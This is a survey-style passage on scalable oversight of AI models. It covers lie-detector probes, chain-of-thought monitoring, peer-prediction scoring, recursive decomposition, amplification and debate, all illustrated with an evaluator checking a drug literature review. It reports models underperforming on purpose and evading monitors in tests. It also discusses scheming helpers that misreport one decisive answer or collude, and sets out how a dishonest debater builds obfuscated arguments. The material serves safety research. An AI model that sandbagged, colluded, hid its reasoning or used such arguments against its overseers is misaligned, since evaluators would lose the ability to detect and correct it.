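Other experiments give less reason for confidence. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) cites work by Taufeeque and colleagues in which probes fell to an average AUROC of 0.376 on unfamiliar tasks after reinforcement learning on the models, though the training never targeted the probes. A value below 0.5 means that the probes usually ranked lies and truths the wrong way round. The paper's own experiments illustrate how this can happen. When a model complies with an instruction to be truthful, the true answer is also the answer it gives, so a probe trained only on such cases may learn to recognise the answer given rather than the true one. Probes trained this way scored near zero on deceptive cases, while probes trained on both truthful and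 deceptive cases scored 1.000. This is the same problem as that of the two reporters, except that here the researchers had examples that could separate them.

Wider training data do not always help. *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026) trained models to say whether they had just lied. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types of lie used in training but reached only 0.70–0.75 on new types, and detectors trained on other lies almost never recognised deliberate underperformance. One possible explanation is that a model can't always observe what caused its answer, and so has no knowledge to report. Simply asking the largest model tested whether it had lied gave an AUROC of 0.98–0.99. *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) got the best results from prompts that encourage honesty and from training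 on general examples of not deceiving. The success of such simple methods suggests that the models tested weren't trying very hard to hide what they knew.

It is also difficult to know whether a test contains real lies. A model trained to say the sky is green is lying only if it still believes the sky is blue, as a post about the paper *Did you lie?* explains. In that paper, Cooney, Africa and Irving surveyed seven families of models that researchers had trained to lie, and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about. They built 13 models whose beliefs they had verified, and probes did poorly at finding those models' hidden goals. Hollinsworth and colleagues later succeeded in the same setting with more data and more powerful probes. This is progress, but most of their training data are simple and artificial, and a future model's beliefs may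 be as hard to verify as its work.

A probe can work even when the model is unwilling to talk. But nobody has proved that every lie leaves a pattern the probe recognises, and developers who penalise the model whenever a detector fires also reward any lie that doesn't set it off. According to *Avoiding AI Deception* (2025), such training can produce either honesty or evasion. The training reduced deception when the detector caught a high share of lies, when the model learned from text other than its own current output, and when a strong penalty kept the model close to its original behaviour.

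### Reading the written reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. If a model writes there that "most of these trials used the same monitor, and its readings look wrong", the evaluator learns about the fault even if the finished review omits it. The evaluator can read this reasoning without access to the model's activations, and can then check what it describes.

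This works only while models write down the thoughts that matter. A 2025 paper with several OpenAI co-authors called the method "fragile", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*. By spring 2026, OpenAI had found some reassuring evidence that reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought. But GPT-6 Astra, released in September, controls its written reasoning better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without detection and could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed. The model's system card, which The Stack quotes, calls the overall change a "substantial decrease" in monitorability.

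OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests that instructed Astra to evade its monitors, and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than its predecessor in other tests. It also found no sign that Astra hides reasoning in innocent-looking text, so evasion may be mostly limited to tasks that require little reasoning. This is only partly reassuring for our evaluator, because working out that the monitors are faulty may take pages of analysis, but deciding not to mention it takes hardly any.

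Future model designs may leave evaluators less reasoning to read. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes safety experts' concern about Astra's looped design, which repeatedly passes intermediate results through the same layers. They mainly feared that other companies would extend the technique until nobody could read a model's reasoning steps.

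An incriminating passage in a model's chain of thought is strong evidence whatever the model's motives. The absence of one is much weaker evidence that the model has nothing to hide once it can choose what to write, because a model that prefers to conceal something has reason to leave it out. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit models beyond reading their chains of thought.

### Scoring answers against other answers

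Peer prediction tries to reward honesty so that the evaluator doesn't have to detect lies. It comes from the branch of economics that designs rules for self-interested people, and *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, ICLR 2026) applies it to language models.

It involves three roles. A source answers a question, and so does a target, without seeing the source's answer. An expert, which can be a much weaker model, estimates how likely the target's answer is before and after reading the source's. The source's score is

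log Pr(target's answer | source's answer) − log Pr(target's answer)

The source gains points if its answer made the expert better at predicting the target and loses points if it made the expert worse. The models take turns in each role.

Suppose two models, the source and the target, have each read the report of the largest trial. Each has a 90% chance of correctly understanding whether patients over seventy benefited, and their mistakes are independent. The expert has not read the report and starts with a 50% probability that the target will answer "no benefit". If the source answers "no benefit", the expert raises that probability to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. If the target then gives the same answer, the source scores log₂(0.82/0.5) = 0.71. Here are the scores available to a source that has concluded there was no benefit, and so expects the target to agree 82% of the time.

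| Source's report | Score if the target says "no benefit" | Score if the target says "benefit" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No benefit" (honest) | 0.71 | −1.47 | 0.32 |
| Something uninformative | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "Benefit" (a lie) | −1.47 | 0.71 | −1.08 |

Honesty earns the highest reward in this example, even though nobody has looked up the trial's result. A classical theorem generalises the example. If all the models and experts share the same correct view of how the models' answers are related (a shared prior), then universal honesty is an equilibrium, meaning that no model can do better by being the only one to lie, and no other equilibrium gives a higher reward.

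The score doesn't simply reward the most popular answer. A presentation by Qiu and colleagues asks the audience how many times a circle of radius 1 rotates while rolling once around a circle of radius 3. Most people say three, but the answer is four. The question appeared in the 1982 SAT, an American college admissions test, and the official answer was wrong. Someone who understands the problem can predict the mistake most people make, but those people can't predict the right answer. A source that explains its reasoning can therefore help an expert predict what even people who disagree with the source will say, which a bare "yes" or "no" can't do.

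Qiu and colleagues tested the method on 37,079 questions in 85 subjects, using the answer keys only to measure results. They first trained an 8-billion-parameter model to deceive, which lowered its accuracy, then trained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores. This recovered most of the loss, although the expert had only 0.135 billion parameters. Training on an ordinary AI judge's verdicts worked less well, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters. Such judges did worse than chance at recognising deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, whereas peer prediction worked even when the deceptive model was more than 100 times the size of the expert. The researchers suggest that a weak expert relies more on the source's answer, so a lie makes the expert's prediction worse and lowers the source's score by more.

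The correlation between a model's average score and its accuracy was about 0.8 in mathematics and biology, but 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. On individual questions, an honest model outscored a deceptive copy of itself between 44% and 81% of the time, depending on the models. Open-ended judgements, such as whether to recommend the drug, may be more like humanities questions than mathematics questions.

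The training experiment also had three ordinary models and only one that the researchers had told to deceive. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive answers began to outscore honest ones once two of the four models were deceivers. Results were better with a much smaller expert, though they were mixed when three of the four were deceivers. None of these models had been trained to coordinate.

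Our example shows why coordination is dangerous. If both models agree to always say "benefit", each scores 0.71 every time, more than twice the average reward for honesty, as long as the expert expects honest answers. An expert that learned of the agreement would predict "benefit" in advance, and the reward would fall to zero. The theorem assumes the expert has this kind of knowledge, which is much of what the evaluator lacks.

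Models can produce the same pattern without coordinating. If two models learned from a press release that wrongly announced a benefit, both will honestly say "benefit" and score 0.71. A third model that read the trial report and correctly says "no benefit" scores −1.47 against each of them. The method rewards agreement that the expert can't otherwise explain, whether it comes from shared knowledge or a shared error.

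Qiu and colleagues prove a second theorem that drops the shared prior and asks instead for a large and diverse pool. The number of participants and the number of experts must each be at least

16(I₀ + L₀)/ε × log((I₀ + L₀)/ε + |A|/δ)

Here I₀ limits how much one answer can tell us about another, L₀ limits how far the models' prior beliefs can differ, ε is the most that a model could gain by lying, |A| is the number of possible answers, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. If I₀ and L₀ are both 1, ε is 0.1 and δ is 0.05, a yes-or-no question requires about 1,300 participants and as many experts. Free text of up to 1,000 characters requires more than a million of each. Smaller pools may work in practice, since the formula gives a sufficient number, which may not be the minimum. But the theorem requires the models' prior beliefs to be independent draws from one population, and developers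 can't meet that condition by running a thousand copies of one model.

Peer prediction is the only method considered here that has a theorem about models that would lie if lying raised their score. The guarantee covers a reward-seeking model acting alone, provided the assumptions about prior beliefs hold. It doesn't cover a scheming model, which could accept a lower score on the one claim that matters to its goal.

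It also might not reveal the faulty monitors. If only one model has detected them, reporting them won't help predict the other models' answers, so the model gains nothing by doing so. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest using a pool so large and varied that a model can never be sure it is the only one to have detected them. They describe this, and their similar answer to collusion, as closer to a heuristic than a robust solution.

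## Can recursive decomposition build a better-informed evaluator from untrusted helpers?

Decomposition could expose the faulty blood-pressure monitors even when no model has a reason to report them. An evaluator can ask which monitor each of the forty trials used, and a person can check each short answer against a page of the trial's report. Together, the answers show that most of the trials used the same device, which perhaps no specialist knew.

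### A tree of questions

Suppose the evaluator has to decide whether the review's final recommendation is right. Part of the tree of sub-questions might look like this:

- Does the evidence justify making the drug the first choice for new patients?
  - Does the drug lower blood pressure?
    - What did each of the forty trials find?
    - Did the trials measure blood pressure reliably?
      - Which monitor did each trial use?
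      - Has anyone compared that monitor with a more accurate one?
  - What side effects did each trial record?
  - How much should the lack of benefit in patients over seventy count against the drug?

Answers move up the tree. Whoever decides whether the trials' blood pressure measurements were reliable sees the answers to the two questions under that one and doesn't need to read forty reports. New facts enter at the bottom, where somebody reads a page and writes down what it says. Combining the answers can lead to new conclusions, but it can't supply a fact that nobody looked up.

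In the toy experiments by Christiano and colleagues, the tree ended in "primitive questions", such as whether a line joins two points in a network. The program that played the human always received the correct answers to these immediately. A real evaluator has to read the page or trust a helper who says they have read it.

In iterated amplification, the model *X* learns one level of the tree at a time from the answers that a human and copies of *X* reach together. To save the human's time, a second model, which the developers also have to trust, learns to imitate how the human splits questions and combines answers. After many rounds, *X* should approximate the answers of an enormous team of people. But the finished model doesn't keep the tree and may reach its answers in a different way. If its answer is that the trials' measurements were reliable, nobody can look up the branch about monitors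 to see why.

### Helpers that evaluate

In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) proposed recursive reward modelling, a version of recursive decomposition for scoring work. People first train an agent A₁ on a task they can judge unaided. A₁ then helps them score the work of a more capable agent A₂, A₂ helps them score A₃, and so on. One of their examples is an agent that writes a fantasy novel. Helpers summarise the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop, so that the user can score the novel without reading all of it. Each helper's task is narrower and easier than writing the novel.

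They explain the scheme's reach with an analogy from logic. Judging work without a helper is like checking a statement of the form ∃*x* φ(*x*), "there is an *x* with property φ", where the agent supplies *x* and the user confirms φ. With one helper, the user can handle statements of the form

∃*x* ∀*y* φ(*x*, *y*)

Let *x* be the literature review, *y* a possible objection to it, and φ(*x*, *y*) the claim that the review survives the objection. The review is good if it survives every objection. This covers claims such as "the review leaves out no relevant trial". Each further helper adds another layer to the formula. The analogy holds only if the helper supplies the most damaging objection it can find. If the helper withholds it, a bad review will appear to the user to survive.

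The sub-questions must also cover everything that matters. Leike and colleagues warn that the next agent might optimise any neglected aspect of its work in an arbitrary direction. If the evaluator's tree had no branch about measurement, the recommendation could rest on faulty monitors even if every answer in the tree were correct. Leike and colleagues suggest that one agent propose how to split the evaluation while another looks for omissions. This helps if the second agent notices the missing branch and reports it rather than concealing it.

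### The argument by induction

Leike and colleagues compare the case for alignment to a mathematical proof by induction. We can set out the argument in three steps:

1. People can train A₁ to be aligned, because they can judge its work themselves.
2. If one agent is aligned, people working with it can score its successor correctly.
3. Training on correct scores makes the successor aligned.

If all three hold, every agent in the sequence is aligned, however capable it becomes.

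The second step works only if a group of aligned members behaves as well as each member does. *universality and security amplification*, an outline of how one might defend such a scheme, treats this as a claim that needs its own argument. For example, ten honest specialists can each assume that someone else has checked the monitors, so that no one checks them. The group must also know everything relevant that the successor knows, as informed oversight requires. The third step can fail even when the scores are perfect, because a model with a hidden goal may score well in order to be deployed.

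*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* describes a variant that tries to strengthen the third step. Whenever the model *M* changes during training, the amplified system Amp(*M*) inspects *M* as well as its answers. But Amp(*M*) includes *M*, so if *M* has already become misaligned, the human is relying on *M* to help find its own misalignment.

Suppose A₅ is misaligned. The second step begins "if one agent is aligned", so we can no longer use it to conclude anything about A₆. A reward-seeking A₅ might still do its job, provided people can confirm the faults it reports and reward it for them. A scheming A₅ could find fault with honest candidates for A₆ and approve one that shares its goal, which would then help evaluate A₇. Nothing inside the sequence corrects this, so the developers would need outside evidence, such as an answer key, to discover it. Even a small risk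 in each generation adds up. If each of twenty generations has an independent 2% chance of becoming misaligned without anyone noticing, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98^20, or about 33%.

Christiano and colleagues point out that decomposition doesn't have to be efficient, because *X* can learn from a group of copies that does only slightly better than a single copy. But a group can do better on average and still get a question wrong because a member deceived it.

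*Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, argues that replies to one objection tend to make other difficulties worse. Its author could find no "concrete setup and consistent simultaneous setting of the variables" in which the whole scheme works. The tree has at least one such tension, because smaller questions are easier to check but make it harder for anyone to notice a problem that appears only when several pages are read together.

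### Accidental errors and chosen ones

Ordinary mistakes can ruin a large tree without any misaligned helper. If a conclusion needs a hundred sub-answers and each is right 99% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that all of them are right is

0.99^100 ≈ 37%

To be 95% sure that all hundred answers are right, the evaluator would need each to be right about 99.95% of the time. Christiano and colleagues saw a mild version of this problem in their experiments. The composite system was slightly less accurate at each level of difficulty than *X* was at the level below, because it needed several correct answers from *X* at once.

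Real conclusions usually don't depend on every answer being right. If a helper misreads the side effects in one small trial, the recommendation will probably stay the same. But a misaligned helper can choose which answer to get wrong. It can answer 99 out of 100 questions correctly and lie about the one that determines the recommendation. Its accuracy will be 99%, the same as that of an honest helper that makes one mistake in 100. A random check of a few answers will probably miss the lie.

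### Three voters instead of one

In 2016, Christiano proposed reliability amplification to stop errors from building up. Three agents discuss a question, each proposes an answer, and they vote on which proposals they approve of. If they can recognise good answers, the group fails only when at least two of the three fail. With voters who are each right 90% of the time and make independent mistakes, the majority is right with probability

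0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 97.2%

If three helpers who are each right 90% of the time always make the same mistakes, their majority vote is no more accurate than a single helper's answer. The difference between shared and independent mistakes is much larger in a tree that needs a hundred correct sub-answers, each from helpers who are right 99% of the time.

| Who answers each sub-question | Each sub-answer right | All hundred right |
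|---|---|---|
| One helper | 99% | 37% |
| Three helpers with independent errors | 99.97% | 97% |
| Three helpers, with half of each one's errors common to all three | 99.5% | 60% |
| Three helpers who always err together | 99% | 37% |

Even independent voters may not keep up when developers repeat the process. Let ε be a helper's error rate. A majority of three is wrong about 3ε² of the time when ε is small, so an answer built from a hundred such verdicts is wrong about 300ε² of the time. Suppose the next generation learns these answers, including the mistakes. Its error rate is lower than before only if

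300ε² < ε, or ε < 1/300

An initial error rate of 1% rises to about 3% after one generation and 22% after two, while an initial rate of 0.1% falls to 0.03% and then 0.003%. Leike and colleagues left open whether errors would accumulate or die away, and in this simple model that depends on the initial rate. Christiano likewise expected his scheme to work when the initial error rate was low enough, as long as voting roughly squared the error rate and decomposition only multiplied it. He also noted that voting leaves agents less time to think about the question, because they spend some of it criticising one another.

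Voting reduces accuracy when the voters are usually wrong. Three independent voters who are each right 40% of the time produce a correct majority 35% of the time. Models could be usually wrong on fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise, where they may have learned from people whose judgement is systematically wrong.

Open-ended work can also make voting less effective. Christiano imagined an agent that picks at random from 99 good answers and one bad one. If agents with good answers can't recognise that other good answers are also good, voting can't bring the failure rate below 1%. He also assumed that the agents have roughly equal abilities. A misaligned agent much cleverer than two honest ones could steer them towards whichever of their own proposals has a flaw they can't foresee.

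Above all, the calculation treats each agent's small chance of being misaligned as independent of the others'. But if the three voters are copies of one trained model, they are all misaligned whenever that model is.

### Inputs that defeat the evaluator

A helper may also be reliable on almost everything but fail badly on a few inputs. Christiano used the term "security amplification" for the problem of making such inputs harder to find. His examples included a phrase that makes an agent misbehave whenever it reads the phrase, and an argument that persuades people even though it shouldn't.

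His proposed method, meta-execution, prevents any single helper from seeing the whole input. If a sentence contains the dangerous phrase, a separate copy of the helper handles each word, and other copies reason about the sentence using only descriptions of its parts. Similarly, a helper might have to decide whether an argument's conclusion follows from two premises without reading the eloquent passage that contains them. An attacker would then have to design a text that leads the helpers to recreate the phrase or the bad argument themselves, which should be harder.

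Christiano later added that meta-execution can't work on its own. Even if it could, it would remove only the weaknesses that a system inherits from human judgement, not those that training introduces. He also wrote that security amplification can't protect an evaluator from the model it is training, because that step still requires informed oversight. It therefore can't repair a chain once one generation has become misaligned.

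### How similar are models' mistakes?

Extra helpers are less useful when they make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared the answers of hundreds of models on public benchmarks and found that two models often give the same answer even when both are wrong. In one case, models from Google and the company Writer were both wrong on about 22% of the questions and gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of those, although neither company had disclosed a link between the models. More accurate models made more similar errors, so a developer who picks helpers for their accuracy may get helpers with less independent errors.

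Some pairs of models are far more independent than others. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) tested four pairs on GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. When at least one model in a pair was wrong, both gave the same wrong answer between 2% and 47% of the time, depending on the pair. Choosing the right pair could help a lot, but developers need an answer key to measure how often a pair makes the same mistakes.

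People may be better partners for models than other models are. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, measured the correlation between errors on safety-related tasks, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that two raters always fail together. It was 0.60 between Claude Sonnet and Gemini, but 0.41 between people and models. To see what 0.60 would mean for voting, suppose three helpers give the same verdict as a single voter on 60% of questions and judge independently on the rest. If each is right 90% of the time, the majority is right

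0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 97.2% ≈ 93%

of the time, so the group gets less than half the benefit of independent voters.

All these figures describe accidental errors. Two scheming helpers with the same goal could look almost independent on every benchmark and still agree to misreport the one trial that matters to them.

### Book summaries and critiques

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI tested decomposition on long texts in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*. They trained GPT-3 to summarise short sections of novels, then to summarise those summaries, until one summary covered the whole book. People could rate the results quickly without having read the book. About 5% of the model's summaries were as good as those written by people, which was impressive at the time. But each higher-level summary draws only on what the summaries below it kept. If the summary of an early chapter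 drops a remark that later identifies the murderer, nobody working at a higher level can restore it. Summarising only the results of each trial would lose the name of the monitor in the same way.

OpenAI then tested whether models could help people criticise answers. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), people found more flaws with a model's help and took only slightly longer. The increase was largest for minor flaws, but the number of serious flaws found also rose. People edited only 15.3% of the model's criticisms they used, which could mean that the criticisms were good or that people accepted them too readily.

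For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, so the researchers knew where at least one flaw was. They then judged critiques on how thoroughly they covered the problems and on whether they invented bugs or complained about trivia. The second measure is needed because a critic can find every real bug by objecting to every line. According to *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), the resulting model, CriticGPT, outperformed individual people, but people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone.

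### Assisted raters

Jain and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, looked for a way to make a human-AI team perform better than the AI alone. In *Scalable Oversight*, a talk about the project, Bridgers (2024) described the aim as helping ordinary raters and an AI fact-checker reach the level of human experts. The fact-checker decomposes its task by splitting a sentence into separate claims. It searches the web for each claim, selects quotations, and gives its reasoning and a verdict. It runs this process 50 times, takes the most common verdict, and uses the share of runs that reached that verdict as its confidence.

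The researchers tested it on 1,918 sentences from Gemini's replies to users. People decided instead for the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower.

| Who judged the sentences | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Individual people | 75.1% |
| A majority vote of people | 80.6% |
| The AI alone | 87.7% |
| The AI, with people judging the 280 low-confidence sentences | 89.3% |
| The same, with people seeing the AI's search results and quotations | 91.3% |

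On the low-confidence sentences, seeing the AI's reasoning and verdict raised individual raters' accuracy from 71% to about 85% when the AI was right, but significantly lowered it when the AI was wrong. Seeing only the search results and quotations raised accuracy to 79% when the AI was right and did not detectably lower it when the AI was wrong. This suggests that in a decomposed evaluation, helpers should give the evaluator the passages they found, not just their conclusions.

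After more practice, unaided raters reached 82.7% accuracy across all the sentences. The quotations then no longer improved raters' accuracy on the difficult sentences, and showing raters the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence reduced it.

The AI in this experiment wasn't trying to mislead anyone, but the design would give a misaligned AI several opportunities to do so. People never judged the 85% of sentences on which the AI was confident, so a misaligned fact-checker could keep a falsehood away from them by confidently approving it every time. The design also guaranteed that the quotations came from real web pages, but not that the AI had chosen them fairly.

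Shi and colleagues tested a method closer to recursive decomposition. Gemini split each task into subtasks, answered the ones it was confident about and left the rest to a person. It split the unresolved parts again if necessary, then combined the answers for the person to review. Three people worked on each of 3,957 tasks, such as spotting deception or judging whether an agent's plan was safe, and the researchers used their most common answer.

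| | Without help | With Gemini's subtasks |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all tasks | 62.5% | 64.5% |
| Accuracy on tasks that Gemini got wrong on its own | 36.2% | 21.8% |
| Unsafe plans correctly identified in one set of tasks | 89.7% | 84.9% |

With decomposition, people did much worse on the questions Gemini got wrong, which are the only ones where they can improve on its verdicts. A developer who looked only at the first row would miss this and conclude that decomposition helped. The drop may be largely because people had little left to do. On questions about different cultures, Gemini had already filled in 96% of the subtasks, and in 86.5% of sessions it left none blank. People mostly reviewed the model's answers instead of contributing their own.

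Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons between conditions don't prove that the assistance caused the differences. They also tested rules for choosing between human and AI answers after collecting both. The human answers contained useful information, since always choosing correctly would have raised accuracy from Claude Sonnet's 65.3% to 78.0% using unaided people's answers. But the rules weren't reliable guides to when to use them. Across 260 combinations of tasks, confidence measures and raters, even the rule that did best on each test averaged 0.3 percentage points below the better of the two sources.

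### When the smallest questions are disputed

The recommendation at the end of the literature review stays difficult even after the evaluator splits it up. A helper can look up how many new patients are over seventy and which other drugs they could take, but the evaluator still has to decide how much the missing benefit for these patients should count.

Christiano and colleagues met the same problem in their example, which compares two designs for a city's transit system. Their tree includes questions that someone can research, such as construction costs and current passenger numbers. It also includes how to weigh immediate costs against distant ones, with a sub-question about how much we care about the future for its own sake. They accept that combining the answers requires value judgements, and hope the model will learn these from people along with everything else.

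Splitting the question is still useful because, if someone checks the trial results, a misaligned helper can't hide a false one behind a vague overall judgement. But the helper can still slant its answer to the disputed question, perhaps with an obfuscated argument whose flaw nobody can locate.

The disputed questions also reappear higher up the tree, wherever someone has to decide how to combine the parts. Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing methods, including recursive reward modelling, have no good way to combine pieces of evidence that may share a flaw. To check whether the forty trials share a hidden fault, an evaluator could ask separate questions about monitors, funding and statistical methods, but no helper could look up the chance of a fault that those questions don't cover.

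## Can debate make a model reveal what the judge does not know?

In a decomposition, the evaluator learns about the faulty blood-pressure monitors only if somebody asks about them. Debate gives a model a reason to bring them up unasked. If one model defends the review's recommendation and another is rewarded for defeating it, the second can win by mentioning the monitors, if it knows about them and the judge can confirm what it says.

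### The debate game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed a game in which two models each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the model that said the most useful true thing. One model's gain is the other's loss, and a model trains by playing against itself. After training, developers can skip the debate and use the opening answer.

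"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a question about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so a judge who heard only these answers would choose Bob. Alice then points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If Alice has no answer, she resigns. The disagreement about the best holiday has narrowed to how long a passport takes, which the judge can look up.

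Neither debater lists the beaches, prices and temperatures that a full comparison would cover. If Alice had responded to the passport point by proposing Hawaii, she would have lost, because switching concedes that Bali is better than Alaska. The debate follows one path through a large tree of possible arguments, and that path is good evidence about the whole tree only if both debaters chose their best moves. Irving and colleagues compare this to Go, where a novice can't tell which of two opening moves is better but can count the score after two strong players finish the game.

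The literature review could produce a similar exchange. Bob says that most of the trials used the same monitor, Alice replies that the manufacturer tested it, and Bob points to a page in a later study showing that the monitor gave wrong readings. The judge has to read only that page. Under peer prediction, a model that was the only one to notice the fault would earn no reward for reporting it, but in a debate it wins by doing so.

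All this depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They say only experiments can show whether it holds in a particular setting. The theorems describe idealised settings where the claim holds.

### What perfect debaters could settle

The first theorem comes from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory needed to solve them. It replaces the human judge with a fast algorithm, one whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. Alone, this judge can solve only fairly easy problems. If a model supplies a solution to check, the judge can handle problems in the class NP. If a second model can raise an objection, the judge can handle statements of the form "there is an *x* that survives every objection *y*", the same form that Leike and colleagues used for an evaluator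 with one helper.

More rounds can let the judge decide harder problems. If debates can grow in proportion to the length of the question, then for every problem in PSPACE there is a fast judge for which optimal play in the debate gives the right answer. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes.

Suppose, for example, that Alice claims there are 78,499 primes below one million, when there are actually 78,498. She has to say how many are in the lower half of the range and how many are in the upper half. The two counts must add up to her total, so at least one is false, and Bob identifies a false one. Alice then splits that half in the same way, and after 20 rounds they disagree only about whether a single number is prime. The judge only has to add up a few counts and check that number. For all numbers of up to 100 digits,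 the debate would take 333 rounds, although nobody could count those primes one by one.

Bob can play this way only if he knows which half contains the false count. The theorem assumes both debaters have unlimited computing power, so he always knows this. A real debater might know that Alice's conclusion is wrong without knowing where her argument fails.

### Obfuscated arguments

Suppose Alice gives an argument with 100 steps, all of which must be true for its conclusion to hold. Exactly one is false, and neither debater knows which, though Bob has other reasons to be sure that the conclusion is wrong. If the judge checks one step at random, the chance of finding the error is one in a hundred. A judge who starts out undecided and finds that one step is correct should lower the probability of a hidden error from 50% to only 49.7%. Even after the judge has checked 50 steps and found them all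 correct, it should still be 33%.

This is an obfuscated argument. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* (2020) reported that dishonest debaters could often construct one when people debated physics problems. It also gave a recipe from formal logic for defending a false statement F. Alice picks some statement A that is as likely to be true as false, then claims both "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false, the first if A is false and the second if A is true. She can defend each claim by a similar method, which doubles the number of claims each time and still leaves exactly one false. After seven rounds there are 128 claims, each with less than a 1% chance of being the false one.

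A question about RSA-2048, the very large product of two primes, has the same structure. Quick tests prove that this number has prime factors, but nobody knows how to find them. Alice can claim that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. Bob knows that one of the claims is false, but he would need to be able to factor the number to say reliably which one.

Barnes and Christiano think a judge could learn to distrust this particular argument, because Bob has a much simpler proof on his side. They found the physics arguments harder to dismiss, because honest arguments were also long and an error in any step could ruin them. Whether the argument was honest or not, the judge heard one debater say that it was probably sound and the other say that it probably contained an error somewhere.

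An honest Alice could reply that Bob would have found the error if there were one. This helps only if she can convince the judge that Bob can find such errors, and she may know this only from experience that she can't put into an argument. Barnes and Christiano concluded that debates between limited debaters can verify an argument only if it is short enough to search for errors or robust enough to stay correct unless many steps are wrong.

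They doubted that such arguments could justify many important decisions. An expert can be rightly 90% confident of an answer but unable to write out a justification that a layperson could check, because the confidence comes from seeing many similar cases. A model might have detected the faulty monitors this way, from a faint pattern in thousands of readings.

### Writing out every step

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, avoid obfuscation by making Alice show all her work. For the literature review, their protocol would go as follows:

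1. Alice writes out every step of the review, including what she predicts a person would say wherever a step needs human judgement.
2. Bob points to one step that he says is wrong.
3. The judge checks that step and nothing else.

Alice can no longer hide a false step among a hundred true ones, because Bob can check them all. The theorem assumes that a person could judge each step and that both debaters can predict the person's answer. The honest debater then needs only slightly more computation than the task requires, and wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. Honesty is a dominant strategy, the best choice whatever the opponent does. The number of human judgements doesn't grow with the length of the review.

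People don't always agree, so a second version lets Alice predict how often they would give each answer. In an example from the paper, Alice reviews studies of whether caffeine helps students learn. She excludes one study and predicts that 75% of people would say it has a clear flaw. If Bob objects, human raters look at the study, and Alice wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to 75%. This version also assumes that small changes in people's answers have only a limited effect on the review's conclusion.

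The number of judgements can be very large even if it doesn't grow. Even if the probability of the conclusion never changes by more than people's answers do, the published protocol requires Alice's prediction to be within 1/600 of the measured share and has the judge collect about 20 million answers to check it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues did not try to find the smallest workable number, and their computer-checked version of the theorem uses different constants. But the theorem doesn't show that a practical number would be enough.

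The protocol also needs a complete written record that people could check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a post about the paper and later work, considers what happens when a model can solve a problem in far fewer steps than a human-checkable version would take. If the model takes 1,000 steps, and each needs another 1,000 to explain to a person, the full record would take a million steps. Alice could instead write only her own 1,000 steps, let Bob choose one, and explain that one in 1,000 simpler steps. This takes only 2,000 steps in total, but obfuscation returns because Alice can now include steps whose truth neither debater knows.

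The post suggests that Bob could set a trap. In the factoring example, he secretly multiplies two primes and asks a fresh copy of Alice, which hasn't seen the debate, whether the product has a factor in a certain range. If the copy wrongly says no, Bob has shown that Alice claims to know things she doesn't. But Bob must be able to create problems with known answers that look just like the ones in the debate. The post gives an example from cryptography where creating even one such problem is too hard.

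### Giving probabilities instead of finding the flaw

Prover-estimator debate, which first appeared in 2025, lets Alice leave most of her argument unwritten. The current version is Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, which corrects an error in the original main theorem. Bob no longer has to find the flaw:

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob says how likely he thinks each answer is.
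2. Alice splits the question into subclaims, and Bob gives probabilities for them, including how the truth of one depends on the others.
3. Alice chooses a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right. She splits this subclaim in turn, and the process repeats.
4. In the last round, the judge decides the remaining claim.

Alice gains points in proportion to Bob's error if she names its direction correctly, and loses points if she gets it wrong. Before the last round, Bob makes an error when his probability for a claim is inconsistent with the probabilities he gives for its parts.

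Consider the hundred-step argument again, and suppose the judge could settle any of its steps directly. Bob says that exactly one step is false and gives each a 99% chance of being true. Alice picks a step and says that 99% is too low. If the step is true, as it is 99 times out of 100, she gains 0.01. If it is false, she loses 0.99. Her average gain is zero:

0.99 × 0.01 − 0.01 × 0.99 = 0

To do better, she would have to know where her own flaw is. Bob can now win without knowing.

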